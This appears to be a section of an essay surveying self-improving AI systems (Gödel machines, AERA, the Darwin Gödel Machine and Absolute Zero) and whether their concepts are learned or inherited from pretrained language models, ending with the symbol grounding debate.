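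Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink called an implementation "ongoing work". *Can Machines Design?* (2018) repeats a warning from the computer scientist Laurent Orseau that the machine would need an extreme amount of computation to run on practical problems. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds that proofs are hard to get for learning systems because the evidence about those systems' performance is noisy.

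Without a working machine, there are no learned concepts to examine. The design also does not resolve the circularity. The machine would receive a stream of bits and would have to discover that some of them came from a single pawn. One of Schmidhuber's suggested environment axioms assigns higher probability to worlds that are easy to compute, which is an inductive bias towards simplicity like those that favour short programs.

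### AERA learns to hold an interview

Schmidhuber and Steunebrink also worked on AERA, a system that did run. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) describe its architecture in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*. AERA starts from a small amount of handwritten code, which they too call a seed. They assumed that no system can build itself completely from scratch.

Their prototype, S1, watched two people whose avatars faced each other across a table in a virtual room. One person interviewed the other about the objects on the table. S1 then took the place of either person. For the first experiment, its seed contained:

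- four commands: move hand, grab, release and point at
- models of what the commands do, such as how grabbing an object links it to the hand
- categories for the input: type of object, colour, speech, and who is interviewing whom
- goals such as pleasing the interviewer, which S1 achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked another question

S1 also had a ready-made speech recogniser and input that labelled every body part. It received the cubes and spheres as separate objects with their types already attached, as TinyCog did with its deer.

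S1's knowledge consists of small models that say what follows from what. It builds a new one when something happens that its existing models failed to predict:

1. It takes the unexpected event and replaces the particular values in it with variables.
2. It pairs this event with an earlier one as a possible cause. If several things happened at the same time, it can combine them into a single cause.
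3. It looks for a simple formula that connects the two, such as new position = old position + speed × time.
4. If the formula needs a value that neither event supplies, it searches further back for an event that does, and makes that event a precondition.

S1 runs these models forwards to predict and backwards to plan, and it discards the ones that perform badly.

S1 could play either role after watching about 17 turns of conversation over two and a half minutes. It had learned that it could move an object by grabbing it and then moving its hand, or by asking the other person to move it. It had linked "there" with pointing, and "it" with whichever object mattered most to its current goal.

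The second experiment was about recycling and used 100 words, including those for bottles, cans and newspapers. S1 had no built-in grammar. It needed about 20 hours and 8,000 turns, 480 times as long as before, mainly because the sentences could vary much more. It then asked and answered questions in whole sentences.

Nivel and colleagues report no errors in either experiment. They judged this from videos of their own system, and two of the developers had played the people S1 watched in the first experiment. A statistical analysis of timing supports the claim that S1 took turns much as people do, though the people's behaviour formed more complex patterns. S1 worked under the same conditions in the test as in the conversations it had observed, so the result provides little evidence of how it would cope with new conditions.

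I think S1's "there" can fairly be called a new concept, because S1 built it by joining a word to a gesture and used it both to follow instructions and to give them. But the seed supplied every feature that went into it. "Petroleum" is a weaker case because, although S1 could learn where the word belongs in "Plastic is made from petroleum", nothing on the table corresponded to the word.

The experiments show less self-improvement than the paper's title suggests. S1 added and removed models, but its learning procedure stayed the same. Nivel and colleagues had also built a way for S1 to model its own operation and change how it used its resources, but S1 did not use it in the demonstration. They deliberately prevented AERA systems from rewriting the part that manages the systems' motivations.

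### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits itself but stopped requiring proof that each change would help, which they consider impossible to find in practice for most changes. For example, a tool for running tests might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Instead, they tried each change and observed the result.

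Their system consists of coding agents. Each agent combines a language model with a program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The model never changes, but the program around it does. At the start there is one agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. Each round goes like this:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but any agent can be picked.
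2. **Propose a change.** The parent examines the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and suggests one new feature.
3. **Edit.** The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. **Test.** The new agent tries ten tasks. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140 (the numbers are for SWE-bench).
5. **Keep or discard.** The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

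On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% in a separate run.

The useful edits let agents view chosen lines of a file and replace a piece of text without rewriting the rest. They also let agents make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

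Two comparisons help to explain the gains. When the original agent wrote all the edits, progress soon levelled off, so it helped that the editing agents had also improved. When the system kept only its latest version, one bad edit made later improvements harder. The archive prevented this by keeping earlier versions too. Two of the agents in the line leading to the best one on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents.

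Choosing the best of many agents on a small test also exaggerates the gain, because luck partly determines which one scores highest. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% on the full set, while the original agent scored about the same on both. The risk of error also grows with the number of edits. If each of 80 accepted edits independently has a 5% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or 98%. Wu and colleagues' method accepts an edit only if the evidence keeps the risk of error over the whole series within a limit. Stricter tests reduce this risk but take longer and reject some real improvements.

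The SWE-bench figures have another weakness. They come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems that people had checked were solvable, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated it "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

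These faults make 50% a poor measure of what the final agent can do, but they don't easily explain the improvement, since the first and last agents used the same model on the same tasks. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5%.

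Later systems can change more of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a score of 78.3% for one recent system on 60 SWE-bench tasks, but that system used a newer language model, so the score may not be due to the method.

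None of the edits is good evidence of a new concept, because the language model may have been reproducing tools from human code, as GPT-5.2 may have done with its helper functions. The model also helps select edits worth trying. Lenat had to invent a special language before small changes to Eurisko's rules made sense, and Zhang and colleagues got much the same benefit from a pretrained model.

### Absolute Zero

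Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, changed the language model itself and left the program around it alone. Their model sets its own exercises and learns from solving them. Each exercise uses a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program reverses a list, the input is [7, 2, 3] and the output is [3, 2, 7]. The model may have to:

- predict the output from the program and the input
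- find an input that makes the program produce the output
- write the program from examples of inputs and outputs

In each round, the model sees some earlier exercises and proposes different ones. Python runs each proposed program to get the right answer. The system rejects programs that fail, use unsafe packages or give different results when run twice. The model then tries to solve the exercises, Python checks its answers, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

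A correct solution earns a reward of 1. The reward for proposing an exercise depends on *r*, the share of several attempts in which the model solves it. The proposal earns 1 − *r*, or nothing if *r* is 0 or 1. It therefore earns 0.75 if the model solves the exercise in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if it succeeds in six. This favours exercises that the model can only just solve. Python provides an outside check, which was missing when models trained on their own most common answers and became consistently wrong.

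Writing a program from examples raises the same problem as the four sightings. An example that turns [7, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 7] fits "reverse the list", but it also fits "swap the first and last items" and infinitely many other programs. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the model describe each exercise in words when it sets it, which helps only because the model has already learned English. They also hold back half the examples for testing, and a longer list among these would distinguish reversing from swapping.

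The "zero" in the name refers to outside exercises. The system received one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without even that. But it had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. The table gives average scores on mathematics and coding tests for four starting models, where B stands for billions of weights:

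| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

After training, the 7B model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. But the same procedure improved Llama, a model of similar size, by less than a third as much. Most of that difference must come from how the two models were built and what they had learned beforehand. Starting scores alone don't predict the gain, since the 14B model started level with the 7B model and improved more.

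Higher scores don't show whether the model formed a new concept or got better at using old ones. In Rey's terms, training may have made manifest what the model already possessed. Zhao and colleagues noticed that their models began writing step-by-step plans as comments in their code, but they compare this to a known prompting method and to similar behaviour in a much larger model.

### What the language models had already learned

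| System | Starting core | What changes | Evidence of a new concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Axioms, a goal and a proof searcher | Any of its code, in theory | None, because no full version has run |
| AERA's S1 | Commands, input categories, simple models and goals | Its models of events | "There" with pointing, built from supplied features |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model and a simple program | The code and prompts around the model | New tools, but of familiar kinds |
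| Absolute Zero | A language model, Python and one trivial exercise | The model's weights | Better scores, which could come from old concepts |

Absolute Zero and the Darwin Gödel Machine have by far the richest cores in the table because they start with pretrained models, even though their designers wrote little code. The models supply concepts that AERA's designers had to write by hand and that a Gödel machine would have to find in its input.

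Learning from human text avoids the circularity because the writers have already grouped things. They call many different animals "deer", and they use one name for a person throughout a biography. The same goes for code. Yudkowsky couldn't say which features would make a recursive and an iterative Fibonacci program look the same. A language model is trained on many programs of both kinds under the name "Fibonacci", so it can learn that they do the same job without a list of those features or a proof.

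These inherited concepts cover some parts of a self-improving system better than others. Programmers have words for files, tools and tests, which are the parts the Darwin Gödel Machine edits. There are no everyday words for what a particular group of weights does. Absolute Zero changes the weights through a fixed training procedure, which doesn't require a concept of what each weight contributes.

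A system can also learn without human text. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) contrasts language models, which start with broad competence, with AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games from scratch by playing against itself. But AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, which define a position, a move and a win. Nobody can write such rules for scientific research or for most of the world outside games.

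AI companies' own research now relies on the same kind of core. Anthropic's latest estimate is that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), meaning that Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction under human oversight (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). The share was below 1% in February 2026, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

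### Are the inherited concepts the system's own?

S1 could say "petroleum" correctly although its world contained nothing to connect the word to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks language models are in this position with every word they use. In 1990 he compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more words that the learner doesn't know. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect to something outside language, such as perception or action.

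According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad's proposal begins with the ability to tell inputs apart and recognise their categories. This grounds a basic set of symbols, and combinations of these can supply the rest, so not every word has to be grounded directly. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". Yudkowsky's 2002 design also put senses before concepts.

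Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, applies the argument to ChatGPT. He argues that grounding through words depends on direct grounding through the senses, which ChatGPT lacks. He attributes part of its surprising ability to patterns in language that appear only in very large amounts of text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly holds that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it, because people supply whatever grounding the models' words have. It adds that people take responsibility for what they say, which it considers part of meaning.

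One reply is that a concept doesn't need a direct connection to the world. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts, and that language models probably capture a good deal of this. A model that represents petroleum as something that comes out of the ground, burns and goes into plastic has much of most people's concept of it, since few people could identify crude oil by sight. Harnad can answer that these people have seen the ground and felt fire, so their chain of definitions ends in direct experience.

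Other philosophers think a word's connection to the world depends on the community of speakers. Hilary Putnam observed that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people could tell the difference. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have suggested that a language model's words might refer in a similar way, since the model learned them from people who use them to refer.

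The dispute looks different for words about code. When Absolute Zero's model predicts that a program will reverse a list, running the program in Python tests the prediction. The word "reverse" therefore connects to something the model can act on and learn from. Harnad could object that Python's output is just more symbols, but a system whose task is to improve programs needs its words to refer to programs. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 1999 when he called code an AI's native environment. By this standard, today's self-improving systems have a better claim to the concept "reverse" than to the concept "petroleum", although they inherited both from people.
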